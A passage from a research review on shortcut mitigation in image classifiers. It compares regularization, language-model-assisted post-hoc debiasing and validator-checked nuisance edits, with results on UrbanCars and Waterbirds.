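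Methods that do not use corrupted inputs can also remove too much. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) found that penalties meant to suppress shortcuts often suppressed stable features too. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested methods in which a language model lists likely nuisances and a program removes them from a pretrained network's features. On UrbanCars, a set of car photographs with misleading surroundings, an uncorrected classifier had 38.7% accuracy on the worst group. The three corrected classifiers scored between 3.2% and 11.3% on that group, and their overall accuracy was also lower.

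Some recent work edits the nuisance instead of corrupting the semantics. A program proposes changes that should leave the label correct, such as a new background, and an automatic validator accepts or rejects them. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) reports that this approach beats methods that use nuisance labels on Waterbirds and UrbanCars if the program can choose from a library that already contains the right edits. But Alavi proves, for a simple linear classifier and noiseless data, that a single wrongly accepted edit can make the classifier ignore the semantics.
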